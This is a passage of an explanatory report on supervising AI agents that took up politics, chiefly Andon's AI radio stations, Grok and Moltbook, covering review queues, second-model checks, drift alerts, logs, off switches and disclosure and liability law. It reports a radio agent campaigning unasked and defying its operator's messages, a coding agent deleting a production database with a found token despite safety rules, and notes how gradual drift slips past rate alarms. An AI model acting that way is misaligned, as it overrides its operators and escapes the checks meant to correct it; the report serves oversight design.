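Human approval is more practical on Moltbook than the site's size suggests. Its 93,714 active agents had written about 1.55 million posts and comments by early March, or about 17 each. Most owners could have read everything their agent wrote in a few minutes. Requiring their approval would catch an agent that had turned to politics by itself, but an owner who wanted propaganda would approve it.

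Reviewers also get careless when nearly every draft is harmless. Airport security has the same problem, and deals with it by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans to check that screeners are still looking. An operator could add a few unacceptable scripts to the queue to see whether the editor stops them.

Delaying an agent's statements takes less work than reviewing all of them, but it only helps if someone checks the drafts before they air. Live radio has long used a delay of several seconds so that a producer can cut an obscenity, but that is too short to decide whether an accusation is fair. An agent could instead hold certain kinds of statement, such as a claim that a named person committed a crime, for a day. Claude could have held its early verdict on the killing of Renee Good in the same way.

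### Rules in the prompt and a second reader

An operator can easily add a line to the system prompt telling an agent to avoid politics. That might have been enough for Claude's station, since nothing in the published part of Andon's prompt discouraged political talk. The line would have needed careful wording, though. The DJ moved on from immigration to strikes, and then to its own working hours, and it's unclear whether a complaint about working hours counts as politics. But a very broad rule might stop the agent from mentioning that a march had closed a road.

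Models don't always follow such rules either. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), note that the models in the persuasion research produced inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". In April 2026, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. The agent had explicit safety rules, but it had also found an access token that allowed the deletion.

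For a radio agent, the equivalent of that token is access to the microphone. An operator who wants a topic limit to hold should therefore enforce it in the harness, for example by removing political stories from the search results or refusing to air scripts that a filter flags, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model following it. None of this would have helped with Grok in July 2025, because the problem was the instructions themselves.

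A second model can do the filtering by checking each draft against a written editorial policy, then approving it, sending it back or holding it for a person to review. It should work from a fresh context, because a reviewer that reads weeks of the agent's protest commentary may start to treat it as normal. It also needs a count of how often the agent has covered each subject, because without one it could approve the same fair bulletin every hour for eight weeks.

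If an agent writes 400 scripts a day, checking them all would cost 60 cents, assuming 1,500 tokens per check and a price of $1 per million tokens. The reviewer would easily have recognised Grok's praise of Hitler, unless xAI had given the reviewer the same outdated instructions as Grok. It would be less reliable at detecting subtler slant, especially if the reviewer came from the same developer as the agent and shared the agent's political lean.

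Moltbook could run such a check on every post, but on a site that size even a low error rate would affect many harmless posts. Jose and colleagues counted 7,012 propaganda posts among 673,127. A reviewer that caught all the propaganda and wrongly held just 1% of the rest would block about 6,700 harmless posts, nearly half of everything it held. Someone would then have to handle a lot of complaints.

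### Watching for a change in the agent

An alert system counts how often an agent uses certain words and notifies a person when the rate jumps. Andon's count of "federal" at Claude's station rose about 850-fold, which would have triggered almost any alert. The count wouldn't show whether the agent was reporting the news or campaigning, so a person would still have to listen to the broadcasts.

Slow changes are harder to catch. Suppose a station's use of political words grows by 5% a day, and an alarm goes off when a day's count is double the previous week's daily average. Each day's count will be only about 21% above that average, so the alarm never goes off, yet after eight weeks the agent is using those words 15 times as often. Also comparing each day with the station's first week would catch the increase.

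The choice of words to monitor also matters. Grok discusses politics all day, so a rise in political terms would be hard to notice, but a sudden rise in "Hitler" would be easy to notice. An alert for any word or phrase that suddenly becomes common would have caught this. It would also have caught "Stay in the manifest", the catchphrase on Gemini's station, which no list of political terms would include. It would miss a Moltbook account that posts propaganda from its first day, because there is no earlier behaviour to compare against.

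At Claude's station, the agent's own broadcasts seem to have kept it on one subject, so clearing old context would address a likely cause of the problem. An operator could wipe the history, playlist and schedule each night and keep only a short set of approved notes.

Clearing an agent's context makes it harder for the agent to acknowledge listeners individually, as Claude's DJ did, because it can't remember yesterday's callers. It also wouldn't have stopped Grok, because the extremism came from the threads Grok was replying to, and it had instructions to match their tone. The Moltbook agents already lose what they have browsed unless they save it to memory, and propaganda still appeared on the site.

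### Andon's messages of encouragement

When Claude's DJ tried to quit, Andon's software sent automated encouragement, which the DJ came to resist as orders from an authority. Sending such messages is a poor way to supervise an agent because they become part of the text that the model continues. The DJ had been broadcasting about strikes and workers' rights, so a cheerful instruction to keep going fit easily into a story about a worker and a boss. Each defiant reply then stayed in the context and made another one more likely.

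The messages also meant that no person had to deal with the problem. An agent that repeatedly tries to stop its own broadcast has probably malfunctioned, whatever the reason, and someone who can read the logs should be brought in. If the operator wants the agent to stop campaigning, the harness can pause it, clear its context or replace its schedule without anyone having to persuade it.

### Labels, logs and an off switch

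Labelling the speaker as AI takes almost no effort, but it would not have prevented any of the three failures. Everyone who read about Andon's stations knew that AI models ran them. Grok's account is openly a chatbot's, and Moltbook is a site for AI agents. Participants in the *Nature* experiments changed their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. A label matters more for a covert account or a cloned voice. It would be more informative if it also included the operator's name and whether a person had read the statement.

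A public log would include everything the agent published, its model and instructions, and the dates of any changes to either. Listeners could check whether a strange broadcast followed a change in instructions, and researchers could work out whose politics an agent was expressing. Posts on Moltbook are already public, so a log there would add the owners' instructions.

The agent's log has to record what the model received, including its instructions. If a public log had shown the outdated instructions that xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, outsiders could have found them on the first day. But publishing everything would expose private details about people who call in or write to the agent.

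The last measure is a named person with the authority and the technical means to stop the agent. This requires little extra if someone is already on call, but that person needs to be watching. xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team in May 2025, but in July the outdated instructions still stayed live for 16 hours. Andon could have switched off Claude's station on any day that winter, and it later paused Grok's station because the output had become so bad. The off switch worked, so the operator of such an agent mainly needs to decide in advance when they would use it.

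### Europe's disclosure rules

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on labelling. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm CMS explains that providers of systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to meet one of these duties, marking synthetic content so that software can detect it.

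Paul, Weiss, another law firm, says the provider must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark what the system generates. It says the deployer, which this reference calls the operator, must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that it publishes on matters of public interest. These duties don't restrict the political opinions an agent can express.

Text on public matters doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the guidelines include politics among these matters and set a high standard for the review, so a cursory check isn't enough. If AI makes a material change after a person has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. An agent that rewrote an approved script to lead into the next song could therefore lose the exemption. The guidelines aren't binding, but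 they give operators a reason to review political text properly.

The rule fits written posts, such as a Grok reply about a government, better than radio bulletins. A bulletin is audio, and an invented voice that imitates nobody may not count as a deepfake. The provider would still have to mark the audio, but a mark that only software can detect doesn't help someone listening in a car.

### American states, platforms and broadcasting law

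The United States has no federal rule of this kind. Deseret News (2026) reports that Utah requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. In Texas, a disclosure bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Rules about advertisements wouldn't apply to Claude's station anyway, because nobody had paid it to campaign.

A broader California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The law would apply to a network of bots posing as voters, but not to an openly artificial DJ. If a foreign government runs the network, though, a state prosecutor has little chance of bringing anyone to court.

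Platforms can act faster than courts because they can remove an account without proving what its owner intended. X's rules have long allowed automated replies only to people who have asked for them or otherwise shown that they want contact. X also offers a label that links an automated account to the person who runs it. These measures mainly prevent spam and disguise. An agent that replies only to people who tag it can comply with the rules and still write something terrible, as Grok did on X, which its own developer owns.

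Broadcasting law mostly doesn't cover stations like Andon's. In the United States, an internet-only station doesn't need a broadcast licence, so it doesn't have the duties that come with one. Even on a licensed station, the equal-time rule covers appearances by candidates, not a presenter's opinions about a government agency. The fairness doctrine, which required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues, ended in 1987.

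Australia has a newer rule specifically about AI voices. Shimabukuro reports that since 1 July 2026, commercial stations there have had to disclose when a synthetic voice hosts a news broadcast or a regularly scheduled programme. The rule is part of a code for commercial radio, so it probably doesn't cover internet-only stations.

### Who answers for what an agent does

The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, thinks companies are responsible for what their agents do. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that treats agents as independent actors and said existing law should come before new law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes Ferguson as saying that "audit trails tell the real story", and concludes that companies will need detailed records of who authorised a task and with what permissions and limits. For a radio agent, those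 records would largely match the log described above.

Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, also wants to use existing laws against AI companies, as Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports. So the idea has support from both parties. But Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision yet backs Ferguson's remarks.

Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That describes Grok in July 2025 quite well, since xAI's own investigation found that the chatbot had been following three lines of instructions. But it is a poor fit for Claude's station, where an audit trail would show an instruction to develop a personality and turn a profit, followed by weeks of campaigning that nobody had requested.

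Brinsa suggests a better way to assign responsibility in such cases, based on what each party controlled. The developer sets the model's default behaviour, the deployer decides what the agent can access, and the user makes the immediate request. Andon is therefore responsible for letting its agents speak in public without an editor, even though it didn't choose the subject, and Anthropic is responsible for how readily its model takes up a cause.

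A company's liability may also depend on what it knew. In a 2024 dissent about an AI writing tool, Ferguson argued that a provider is liable for a customer's misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. That case was about fake reviews, but similar reasoning would make it harder for an operator whose agent has already campaigned once to claim that it didn't expect the agent to do it again.

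Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether US law covers agents that act against their operators' wishes. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are a poor fit for such agents because they require a person to have acted intentionally. Public officials who sue for libel face a similar problem, because their case depends on what the publisher knew.

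The FTC's powers also concern trade, and criticising immigration enforcement isn't a deceptive trade practice. A company that sold an agent as neutral, knowing that it campaigned, would be at more risk of FTC action. The agency's separate proposal to police the accuracy of AI answers would go much further. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that it would make the government an arbiter of truth.

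### Matching review to audience and subject

The main objection to supervision is that it defeats the purpose of an agent. If a person has to read every line an AI DJ says, the station might as well pay that person to be the DJ. Review would also have ruined Andon's experiment. Its co-founder lukaspetersson wrote that the company lets AIs run businesses "without humans in the loop" to find out what goes wrong.

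Having a person review everything an agent says on a music station would take too long, and most of it doesn't need review. Suppose the agent writes 400 scripts a day, 20 of them political, and a person needs two minutes to judge each script. Reviewing all 400 would take more than 13 hours. If a second model flags 18 of the political scripts and four others by mistake, the person reads only those 22, which takes 44 minutes. Two political scripts a day still go unread, which may be acceptable for a station with nine listeners but not for a bot that texts a million voters.

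An operator could therefore set the level of review by both subject and audience:

| Subject | Small audience | Large audience, or private messages to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Music, sport and weather | A person samples the output each week | A second model reads everything, and a person samples it each day |
| News about governments and parties | A second model reads everything and holds doubtful drafts | A person reads it before publication |
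| Accusations against named people; appeals to vote, march or donate | A person approves each one | A person approves each one, and the operator's name goes with it |

Under this scheme, a person would have had to approve the 4 March broadcast that sent listeners to campaign groups, even though almost nobody was listening. A second model would have checked the January broadcasts. It should have held back the one that condemned the White House, and might have let "Roar" through.

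Audience size is an awkward basis for a rule because it can change in a day, as it did when Andon opened the stations to the public in May. The operator has to raise the level of review before a launch. Small audiences also add up if a thousand agents on the same model take up the same cause. No single operator would notice that, so the model's developer has to watch for it.

Sorting drafts by subject depends on someone's judgment of what is political. A reviewer who thinks of strikes as politics and praise for the police as community news will hold drafts about strikes and pass drafts that praise the police. Swapping the political sides in a sample of drafts, as Anthropic does with its prompt pairs, would show whether the sorting is even-handed.

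The workload also grows when an agent keeps returning to politics. If 300 of the 400 daily scripts are political and the second model catches the same share, the person has about nine hours of reading a day and will soon fall behind. The harness should then alert the operator and keep the drafts off the air until someone has read them. A radio station can play more music in the meantime.
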